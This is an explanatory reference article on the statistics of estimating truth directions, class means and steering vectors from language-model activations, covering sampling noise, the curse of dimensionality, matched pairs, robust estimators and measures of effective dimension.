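# The curse of dimensionality in estimating directions and class means from neural network activations

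## Activations, directions and the curse of dimensionality

Language models handle text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. To study what a model represents, researchers often summarize a concept by computing a single vector that distinguishes examples of the concept from examples without it. This vector has several thousand entries, but researchers compute it from only a few dozen to a few thousand examples. Statisticians call the problems that come with so many dimensions the curse of dimensionality. There are several such problems, and a lesser-known one matters most for these vectors.

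### Activations and a running example

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in this way.

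An activation is the list of d numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token position, treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), d is 4,096. It is 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B and 2,304 even in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B.

The running example is a truthfulness direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, assembled simple statements that are uncontroversially true or false, many of them of the form "The city of Paris is in France." They recorded the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. They chose this position because copying activations from around the end of a true statement into the model's processing of a false one shifted the model's odds of answering TRUE. Poulis and colleagues reused the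 city statements on newer models. Of the 1,594 statements, half true and half false, they trained on 1,116, or about 558 per class, to estimate a direction in 4,096 dimensions.

### The vectors people estimate

The simplest vector is a class mean. The mean of the true statements is the coordinate-by-coordinate average of their activations, which is the centre of their cloud of points. Subtracting the mean of the false statements gives the mean difference, a vector from the false centre to the true one. We write δ for the mean difference that unlimited data would give and δ̂ for the estimate from the available data.

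The class means don't describe how the points scatter around them. This scatter is large because the statements differ in city, country and much else besides truth. The within-class covariance Σ, a d × d matrix, records it. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate around its class mean, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together. For d = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 1,116 statements.

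An eigenvector of Σ is an axis of the cloud. If the cloud is cigar-shaped, the first eigenvector runs along the cigar, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. In symbols, Σv = λv, so multiplying by Σ stretches or shrinks v without turning it. The cloud has d such axes, all perpendicular, and their eigenvalues add up to the total variance.

A principal component is a direction computed from the whole dataset without using the labels. Marks and Tegmark plotted their tidiest datasets along the top two components and saw true statements separate from false ones in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. This doesn't always happen, because the top components capture whatever varies most, which may not be truth. When Marks and Tegmark took the activation from the last word of the statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so those ending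 in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

A linear probe is a vector w trained to predict the labels. Its score for an activation h is the dot product w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. The usual training method is logistic regression, which adjusts the d weights until true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. Marks and Tegmark pointed out that if the model also represents another feature along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from that feature, so the probe no longer points along the truth direction. The mean difference avoids this tilt in their scenario. Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of Σ gives the Fisher discriminant, which is deliberately tilted to classify better.

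The most accurate of these vectors isn't necessarily the best description of the model, because a probe can get some of its accuracy by tilting away from the direction it is meant to estimate. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared several and found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples) were the most accurate, and that the mean difference was reasonably accurate.

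### Reading and steering

People use these vectors in two ways. One is to read a concept off the activations, and the standard measure of success is AUROC. For a probe that separates true statements from false ones, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on plain statements but scored near 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

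AUROC is informative only on statements that were not used in training, because with 1,116 points in 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the training set perfectly, however the statements are labeled, even at random.

Probes may also pick up on the wording of statements rather than their truth, though this is a fairly minor worry for the truth datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of the statements, with no access to a model. After training on the city statements and their negations, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes reached 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer in the two larger LLaMA-2 models.

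The other use is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change what it does. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, worked with models that write out long chains of reasoning. They averaged the activations at places where a model backtracks, meaning it drops its current approach and tries another. They then subtracted the overall average and rescaled the result to the length of the average activation. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced backtracking. Because the rescaling sets the length of the whole vector, including its sampling noise, a noisier estimate shifts the activations just as far as a more accurate one.

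Both uses rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, because a displacement added to activations and a readout that scores them are different kinds of object.

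The distinction matters when comparing a mean difference with a probe. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. Suppose there are only two coordinates, and the mean difference and the probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If the first coordinate is rescaled so that its values double, the mean difference becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same scores. The cosine drops to 0.8, although the model has not changed. Yao and colleagues argue that a cosine presupposes a choice of geometry, which papers rarely state.

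### Bellman's phrase and its two senses

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" comes from Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, a method for solving decision problems in stages. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) traces it to the preface of a 1956 technical report, where Bellman gathered the difficulties of problems with many variables "under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'". Other accounts date it to 1957.

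Bellman's difficulty was covering a high-dimensional space with points. In the standard illustration, given in the UC Davis lecture notes *Surprises in high dimensions*, 100 evenly spaced points cover a line segment at a spacing of 0.01, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, points. At d = 4,096, a grid with two points per axis would need about 10¹²³³. Methods that rely on nearby examples therefore run out of data. IEEE's *High dimensional data* lists nearest-neighbour regression and kernel density estimation among these methods.

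Estimating a single vector, such as a mean, is a much milder problem. The squared errors in its d coordinates add up, but each shrinks as the number of examples n grows. The total squared error is therefore proportional to d/n, so it grows linearly with d rather than exponentially.

Halving the squared error of an estimated mean takes twice as much data, whatever the dimension d. Estimating an unknown function of d variables takes far more data when d is large, if we assume only that the function doesn't change too abruptly. The best achievable squared error in the worst case then shrinks like n to the power −2/(2+d), where n is the number of samples. Halving it takes 64 times as much data in ten dimensions and 2²⁰⁴⁹ times as much in 4,096 dimensions, which is infeasible.

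Work on truth directions falls under the d/n problem because researchers assume that truth lies along a single direction. When they compute a mean difference, they estimate only the d entries of that direction, not the truth value of every point in activation space. If truth instead follows a curved surface or forms separate clusters, the coverage problem returns in full. If the assumption holds, the exponential number of examples needed for coverage doesn't rule out locating the direction from 1,116 statements, though a high AUROC doesn't show that there is no curse at all. In the running example, d/n is about 7 (4,096 dimensions to 558 examples per class). Whether that is high depends on how far apart the two class means are compared with the scatter around them.

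### Three facts about high-dimensional space

The geometry is easiest to see in a toy model where every coordinate of every point varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table and toy results below are calculations made for this reference, not published findings.

| Dimensions | Spread of distances between random points, as a share of the average distance | Typical size of the cosine between two random directions | Total error if every coordinate is off by 0.1 |
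|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 4,096 | 1.1% | 0.016 | 6.4 |

**Distances become nearly equal.** In 4,096 dimensions, two random points are about 90.5 apart, give or take 1. If half the points represent true statements and are shifted 5 units along one direction, the typical distance between a true and a false statement rises only to 90.6. That increase is well within the ordinary variation, so comparing statements pair by pair reveals almost nothing about the shift. But projecting the points onto the direction of the shift separates the two groups by 5 standard deviations, with an AUROC above 0.999. Averaging many examples is one way to find that direction. Real activations have more contrast between distances than this toy model because their coordinates are correlated.

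**Random directions become nearly perpendicular.** The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 at this size. A cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable in three dimensions, but here it is about six standard deviations from zero. This scale helps interpret a result from Poulis and colleagues, who trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes were almost perpendicular. Sampling noise alone probably can't explain this, since probes trained with differently worded instructions aligned closely with each other on comparable amounts of data.

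The 1/√d rule assumes that every direction is equally likely. Activations vary far more along some axes than others, so noise is larger along those axes, and two unrelated estimates can overlap by more than 0.016. The relevant number of dimensions is then something like the participation ratio rather than d. This ratio estimates how many dimensions carry most of the variance.

**Small errors in many coordinates add up.** If we estimate the mean difference in the toy model, where the true shift has length 5, from 50 true and 50 false statements, each coordinate is off by about 0.2, or a fifth of a standard deviation. That would be a fairly small error for a single quantity, but over 4,096 coordinates the errors combine into a noise vector of length 12.8, more than twice the length of the true shift. The cosine between the estimate and the true shift is about 0.36. With 558 statements per class,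 as in the city data, the noise shrinks to 3.8 and the cosine rises to 0.79.

The AUROC on new statements barely reflects any of this. It is above 0.99 for the larger sample and still about 0.90 for the smaller one, because the noise is spread over thousands of directions and adds little to any one statement's score, while the part of the estimate that points along truth still separates true statements from false ones. The vector from 50 examples per class is therefore a pretty good probe, but it describes the truth direction in the toy model poorly, since noise makes up about 87% of its squared length. Steering with it would push the activations mostly in directions unrelated to truth.

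## Sampling noise in class means and mean differences

In the toy model, a mean difference computed from 50 examples per class was mostly noise. The expected share of noise depends only on the total variance of the activations, the number of examples and the length of the true mean difference. This holds for any distribution with finite variance. The worked numbers in this section were calculated for this reference unless a source is named.

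### The error of a class mean

Suppose a researcher has n independent examples of one class. The activation of example i is μ + eᵢ, where μ is the true class mean and eᵢ is the example's deviation from it. The estimated mean is the average of the n activations, so its error is the average of the n deviations.

Consider one coordinate, with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n deviations has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The squared length of the whole error vector is the sum of the squared errors in the d coordinates, so its expected value is the sum of the d variances divided by n. The sum of the variances is the trace of Σ:

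expected squared error of a class mean = tr(Σ)/n

Correlations between coordinates don't affect tr(Σ)/n, because the trace uses only the diagonal of Σ. If every coordinate has variance 1, the expression equals d/n. Anderson and Phillips (2025) point out in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that a large d does not by itself make the estimated mean inaccurate. If the total variance stays bounded, the estimate can be accurate even with more dimensions than examples.

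The error of the estimated mean difference δ̂ is the error of one class mean minus the error of the other. Its squared length is the sum of the two squared errors plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero when the two samples are independent, so the expected squared errors add. If both classes have n examples and the same covariance Σ, each mean has an expected squared error of tr(Σ)/n, and δ̂ has an expected squared error of 2·tr(Σ)/n.

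When class sizes are unequal, the smaller class contributes most of the error. This matters for concept activation vectors, which usually compare a few examples of a concept with a large random sample. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept examples fixed and redrew the N random ones. In theory the variance of the mean difference is then tr(Σ)/N, and they measured a decline of roughly 1/N in image, text, tabular and image-text models. But sampling n concept examples adds a further tr(Σ)/n, which more random examples don't reduce. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples. Starting from 50 examples on each side, adding unlimited random examples would remove only half of the variance.

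In these formulas, n is the number of independent examples. Activations at different tokens of the same text are correlated, so adding tokens from the same texts reduces sampling noise less than adding new texts. If tokens from the same text share half of their variance, 1,000 tokens drawn from 50 texts, 20 from each, are worth about 95 independent examples.

### The angle between estimate and truth

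Write the estimate as δ̂ = δ + ε, where ε is the combined error of the two means. To find the cosine between δ̂ and δ, we need two quantities:

- The dot product δ̂·δ equals ‖δ‖² + ε·δ.
- The squared length ‖δ̂‖² equals ‖δ‖² + 2ε·δ + ‖ε‖², and ‖ε‖² averages 2·tr(Σ)/n.

The term ε·δ averages to zero. It is also small if the noise spreads over many dimensions, because only the part of ε along δ contributes to it. Dropping it and squaring the cosine gives

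cos² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2·tr(Σ)/n)

The signal and the noise are equal when n reaches n₀ = 2·tr(Σ)/‖δ‖². The formula simplifies to cos² ≈ n/(n + n₀), so at n = n₀ the estimate is about 45 degrees off.

For example, if d = 4,096, every dimension has unit variance, and ‖δ‖ = 8, then the total variance is 4,096 and n₀ = 8,192/64 = 128.

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Typical length of δ̂ (true length 8) | Accuracy on new examples |
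|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 58° | 15.1 | 98% |
| 500 | 0.89 | 27° | 9.0 | 99.98% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 9° | 8.1 | 99.996% |

Real datasets can have a much smaller n₀ than this. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), most vectors computed from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector computed from 500 pairs.

The ratio ‖δ‖²/(2·tr(Σ)), which is 1/n₀, also helps predict whether steering will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed it from the estimated vectors for 38 datasets in six models. Its correlations with steerability, meaning how much the model's preference for the target answer rises per unit of steering strength, ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Some of this correlation could arise simply because a longer vector changes the activations more per unit of strength.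 But on the 26 persona datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one model as the exception.

They also built synthetic data in which they knew the true direction. In these data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The formula predicts a close relationship because every run used 400 pairs, and with the number of pairs fixed, the cosine depends almost entirely on the ratio.

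### Why the estimate is too long

The same algebra shows that δ̂ tends to be longer than δ. Its expected squared length is ‖δ‖² + 2·tr(Σ)/n, because noise perpendicular to δ can only add length. In the example, δ̂ estimated from 50 examples per class is nearly twice as long as δ. Even if the two classes were identical, δ̂ would have a length of about 12.8.

A longer mean difference is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a concept more strongly, particularly when the datasets differ in size. Noise also adds about 1/n to Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio when the ratio is computed from δ̂. In the example, the true ratio is 0.008, but the estimate from 50 examples per class is 0.028.

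The correction is to subtract the expected noise:

corrected ‖δ‖² = ‖δ̂‖² − tr(S₊)/n₊ − tr(S₋)/n₋

Here S₊ and S₋ are the sample covariances of the two classes, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. The estimate uses only their diagonals, so it requires d variances per class rather than millions of covariances. It is correct on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is small. A negative estimate provides no evidence that the class means differ.

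With 50 examples per class, the corrected length in the example is about 8, give or take 0.3. The length estimate is therefore accurate to within 4%, even though δ̂ points 58 degrees away from the true mean difference. Shortening δ̂ to the corrected length doesn't change its direction, but dividing the corrected squared length by ‖δ̂‖² gives a quick estimate of the squared cosine of the angle between δ̂ and the true difference.

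The length of δ̂ also matters for steering. Without rescaling, adding δ̂ still moves activations about 8 units along δ, which is the right amount. If a researcher rescales δ̂ to a fixed length, as Venhoff and colleagues did, it moves activations along δ by only 53% of that length.

### Accurate classification from a poor direction

A simple classifier scores each new activation by its dot product with δ̂ and puts the threshold midway between the two class means. Its accuracy depends on the distance between the means along δ̂ relative to the scatter in that direction. If δ̂ is at an angle θ from δ, this distance is ‖δ‖·cos θ. With 50 examples per class, it is 8 × 0.53, or about 4.2. The scatter has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so each mean is about 2.1 standard deviations from the threshold, and about 98% of new examples fall on the correct side.

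The true direction would classify 99.997% of examples correctly, so an error of 58 degrees lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. As in the toy model, most of the noise barely affects the scores.

Accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a direction has been estimated. A perfectly estimated direction between two classes only 4.2 apart would also give 98%. If two researchers each collected their own 50 examples per class, both their classifiers would be 98% accurate, but their estimated directions would be about 74 degrees apart.

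Accuracy on the training examples is even weaker evidence, because each example pulls its own class mean towards itself. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), which studies nearest-mean classification in vision, audio and language models, calls this effect negligible for large samples, but even thousands of examples per class may not be enough. With random labels in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, a nearest-mean classifier would correctly classify practically all of its training examples with 50 per class, 97% with 558 and 74% with 5,000. Real activations vary along fewer dimensions, which lowers these accuracies.

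### Matched pairs

Researchers can reduce the noise without collecting more examples by choosing positive and negative examples that resemble each other. For example, the activations for "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" both contain a deviation due to Paris, and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

Suppose the two members of a pair share a fraction ρ of their variance. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the expected squared error of δ̂ falls from 2·tr(Σ)/n to

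2·(1 − ρ)·tr(Σ)/n

where n is the number of pairs. If ρ is 0.9, then 50 pairs are as good as 500 unmatched examples per class, and the cosine in the running example rises from 0.53 to 0.89. If ρ is 0.5, it rises only to 0.66. If the pairs share nothing, there is no gain at all. The Paris pair, for instance, still differs in everything the model represents about France and Japan, and those differences cancel only by averaging over many countries.

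*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every pair differs by the same vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly. Taking the first principal component of the differences, a common alternative, fails in this ideal case because the differences don't vary.

The benefit of pairing comes from choosing examples that match. The average of the pair differences always equals the difference of the two class means, so pairing unrelated examples afterward doesn't change the estimate. As an example of careful matching, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses, for each of five personality traits, 200 sentence pairs matched for length, topic and syntax.

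*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead pairs each positive activation with the nearest negative one in its batch, and several positives may share a negative. This does change the average, because it gives some negatives more weight than others. It can cancel much of the noise only if close matches exist. They don't in the toy model, where the nearest of 1,000 candidates is only about 3% closer than a typical one. Real activations have more structure, so the search could work much better on them, for example if it finds the same word in a similar context.

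Matching also protects against topic skew in the training data, which more data can't fix. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared two training sets of equal size for ten concepts. One had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of examples came from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the vector obtained by subtracting the overall mean had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, but this required known topic labels. A larger sample with the same skew would only estimate the wrong vector more precisely. If each positive example had a negative partner on the same topic, most of the topic difference should cancel.

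Answer letters can cause a similar problem in multiple-choice data. If the positive answer were always A, the vector would partly encode the letter. Bhattarai and Alhanai assigned the letters at random, which turns a systematic error into noise that shrinks as n grows.

### Outliers and wrong labels

An average gives every example the same weight, however unusual it is. One activation 1,000 units from the rest moves the mean of 50 examples by 20 units, more than twice the length of δ in the running example. Such outliers occur in heavy-tailed data, where rare extreme values contribute much of the variance. The formula tr(Σ)/n still holds on average if the variance is finite, but most samples contain no extreme example and have smaller errors than the formula predicts, while a few have much larger ones.

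Anderson and Phillips describe bad examples that all lie in the same direction but are no further from the mean than the good ones, which makes them harder to spot and remove than a single distant outlier. With unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, good examples are about 64 units from their mean. If 10% of the data formed a tight cluster at that distance, it would shift the mean by about 6.4 units, and collecting more data of the same quality wouldn't reduce the shift.

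Statisticians have proposed several robust alternatives to the plain average:

- **Median of means** splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages in every coordinate.
- **The trimmed mean** discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- **The Lee–Valiant estimator** makes a rough first estimate of the centre, then drops or discounts the points furthest from it when computing the final average.

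On clean data, Anderson and Phillips found no substantial improvement over the plain mean, and robust estimators can be less accurate. For Gaussian data, the coordinate-wise median has roughly 50% more squared error than the mean. With 50 examples per class, using the median would lower the cosine in the running example from 0.53 to 0.45. If the data are skewed, the median and the trimmed mean also estimate a different centre from the mean, so the difference between the two classes' estimates need not converge to δ.

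If a fraction q of the labels in each class is wrong, the expected mean difference is (1 − 2q)·δ, which is shorter than δ but points the same way. The noise doesn't shrink with it, so an estimate from a finite sample is less aligned with δ. In the cosine formula, wrong labels have the same effect as multiplying n by (1 − 2q)². With 20% wrong labels, 500 examples per class are equivalent to 180 correctly labelled ones, and the cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.76.

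In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested these problems on steering vectors for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, in three language models. They built each vector from 800 pairs and corrupted up to 40% of them. Swapping the labels shortened the vector but barely changed its direction, which fits the calculation if their n was well above n₀. Steering became clearly weaker once more than about 20% of pairs were corrupted. They had fixed the steering strength in advance, and noted that tuning it afterwards could restore almost all of the lost effect.

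Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour did more harm, because it turned the vector towards that behaviour. In some cases, steering then induced the other behaviour as well. Using ten times as much data didn't remove the problem.

The Lee–Valiant estimator helped in most of these tests and barely reduced performance on clean data. Median of means and coordinate-wise trimming mostly performed about as badly as the plain average. Applying a robust estimator to the pair differences, instead of to each class separately, gave no consistent benefit. Lee–Valiant sometimes failed when the two behaviours were similar. In one case it discounted the good examples and moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour. Lee–Valiant seems a reasonable default for data of doubtful quality, but checking the labels and sources is safer.

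### Few-shot learning from class means

A difference between class means can classify accurately even when its direction is poorly estimated, which helps explain a result from neuroscience. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took an image network trained on 1,000 categories and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They averaged the activations of the training images in each new category and assigned each test image to the nearer of two averages. This was 92.0% accurate with one training image per category and 98.6% with five.

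Their theory predicts the error rate for a test example of class a, against an alternative class b, as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio. With n training examples per class, the main terms are

SNR = ½ · [‖Δ‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/n] / √[1/(D·n) + ‖Δ·U_b‖²/n + ‖Δ·U_a‖²]

The formula involves four properties of the two clouds of activations:

- **Signal.** Δ is the difference between the class means divided by R_a, where R_a² is the total variance of class a. Better separated classes give a larger ‖Δ‖².
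- **Bias.** The term with R_b²/R_a² appears because noise makes an estimated mean look further away than it is, and more so for the class with more variance. Test examples therefore tend to land in the tighter class. With one training image each, the network was 87% accurate on prairie gentians against plumbagos, but only 44% accurate on plumbagos against prairie gentians.
- **Dimension.** D is the participation ratio of class a. A larger D reduces the noise.
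- **Overlap.** ‖Δ·U_a‖² is ‖Δ‖² times the share of class a's variance that lies along Δ, and ‖Δ·U_b‖² is the same for class b. The overlap with class a isn't divided by n, so it limits accuracy even with unlimited data.

If the two classes have the same covariance, a second term of size 1/(D·n) belongs under the square root. With it, the formula gives a ratio of 2.1 for the running example at n = 50, which matches the 98% accuracy above. The main terms alone give 2.6, which is slightly too high.

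The predictions closely matched the measured errors in image networks and in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the same theory to the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in accuracy between regions of human visual cortex came from the distance between class means, while differences across most layers of image networks came from dimension.

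High dimension can help because the noise in an estimated mean is then nearly perpendicular to a new example, so it has little effect on the example's score. High dimension also favours class means over nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new example with every stored one. Sorscher and colleagues found that the number of examples nearest-neighbour classification needs to outperform class means grows exponentially with D. This growth is an instance of Bellman's coverage problem, which averaging avoids.

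But the benefit depends on the total variance staying fixed as it is spread over more dimensions. If each added dimension adds one unit of variance, the noise grows. With ‖δ‖ = 8 and n = 50, going from 100 such dimensions to 4,096 lowers the cosine from 0.97 to 0.53 and the accuracy from over 99.99% to 98%.

Concentrating the same total variance in fewer dimensions also doesn't improve the estimated direction, because the cosine formula contains tr(Σ) but not D. Suppose the total variance of 4,096 in the running example were spread equally over only 100 dimensions, and δ lay within them. The cosine at n = 50 would still be about 0.53, but accuracy would fall from 98% to about 63%. Even the true direction would reach only 73%, because activations would vary much more along it. Predicting a noisy vector's accuracy therefore requires knowing how many dimensions the activations use as well as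 their total variance.

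## How many dimensions activations actually use

A model's width d is an upper limit on the number of dimensions its activations use. Most of the variance lies along a minority of axes, and in some layers nearly all of it lies along one. Rules that assume equal variance in all d dimensions, such as the 1/√d spread of random cosines, can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. The worked numbers here are calculations for this reference unless a sentence names a source.

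### Three ways to count dimensions

If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances along the axes of the cloud, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 when a single axis carries all the variance. Computing it doesn't require the eigenvalues, because the numerator is the squared trace of Σ and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of Σ.

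Effective rank uses the share of the variance on each axis, pᵢ = λᵢ/(λ₁ + … + λ_d), and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

ER = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

It also runs from 1 to d. Squaring the eigenvalues makes the participation ratio depend mostly on the largest ones, while entropy is more sensitive to the long tail of small ones, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out. Some researchers compute the shares from singular values, which gives the tail even more weight because singular values scale like standard deviations instead of variances. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses this version for the residual stream.

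Intrinsic dimension (ID) is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify a point in the dataset, even if the points lie on a curved surface. Estimators infer it from the distances between neighbouring points. As ID increases, the distances to a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours become more similar. If the density is roughly constant around each point, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds x with probability 1/x^ID. The TwoNN estimator finds the ID that best fits the observed ratios. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) used TwoNN and two other estimators in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*. One was a maximum-likelihood estimator, which averages the log ratios over several neighbours and takes the inverse. The other was GRIDE, which uses more distant neighbours to reduce sensitivity to noise.

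These measures can give very different values for the same data. For example, one cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions might have a variance of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the others. Another might be a closed curve in the same space, where a single number t determines every coordinate. Its coordinates are cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t, and the rest are zero.

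| Measure | One dominant axis | Winding curve |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 26 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 1,313 | 100 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 4,019 | 100 |
| Principal components that hold half the variance | 1,549 | 50 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 4,096 | 1 |

For sampling noise, the participation ratio is the most useful of these measures because it determines the size of chance cosines. Intrinsic dimension can be misleading here because the average of a few points on the winding curve generally lies off the curve, and its error can point in any of the 100 dimensions. The two kinds of measure also seem to reflect different properties of language models. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) found that intrinsic dimension reflected semantic aspects of how sentences are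 composed, while linear dimensionality reflected superficial ones.

Estimating the participation ratio (PR) accurately requires enough data. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that the usual estimate is biased and provides a correction. The usual estimate makes 1/PR too large by about 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With 500 examples, a cloud with a true ratio of 40 appears to have a ratio of 37, which is a small error, but a cloud with 4,096 equal dimensions appears to have only 446. Random-matrix theory describes the same distortion as a band of eigenvalues that pure noise would produce. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) compares this band with the spectra of real activations.

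### Measurements across layers

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) collected activations at individual words in sentences and counted the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance.

| Model | Width | 50%, first layer | 50%, middle layer | 50%, last layer | 90%, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 | 240 | 35 | 2,051 |
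| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 | 310 | 41 | 2,279 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 | 8 | 11 | 794 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 113 | 1 | 118 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

These counts give an upper bound on the participation ratio, which can't exceed about 4K if K components account for half the variance. The ratio is therefore at most about 900 in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 140 in the last layer, and it could be much lower. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, one component accounts for at least 90% of the variance, so the ratio is below 1.3.

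The layers that use the most dimensions differ between models. The number of dimensions needed to capture half the variance is lowest at the last layer in Llama and OLMo-2, but in the middle in GPT-2-XL. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models of the smallest GPT-2 size (768 dimensions) and also found a dip in the middle, where the participation ratio fell to about 10 before rising to 70 or more at the last layer. Changes made by different parts of the same layer can partly cancel. At the narrowest layer of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that attention (the step that mixes information between tokens) raised the effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP (the step that processes each token separately) lowered it by about 7%.

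You also can't tell from a model's performance how many dimensions it uses. When Oskin trained models to keep every layer aligned with the final output, the number of effective dimensions in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14, but perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are lower still. Joshi and colleagues estimated it at the last token of each prompt in 28 models with widths of 768 to 4,096, and most values were between 5 and 37. In the MLP outputs, the estimates peaked around the middle layers and then fell, while in the residual stream they changed more smoothly. They warn that these estimators are noisy.

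All these figures depend on the data. Words drawn from varied sentences differ in more ways than statements about cities do, so the ratio for a concept should be computed from the within-class covariance of that concept's own dataset.

### A shared mean and a few huge coordinates

Real activations are also centered far from the origin, unlike those in the toy model, so they point in broadly similar directions. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath, who described a dominant shared direction in word embeddings in 2018, and to Ethayarajh, who extended it to BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found that typical cosines between transformer activations are far higher than those between random vectors with equal variances.

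A high average cosine shows that the mean is away from the origin, but doesn't show whether the variance is uneven. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the mean makes activations look perfectly isotropic by average cosine without changing how their variance is distributed. Centred activations can therefore still have a very low participation ratio.

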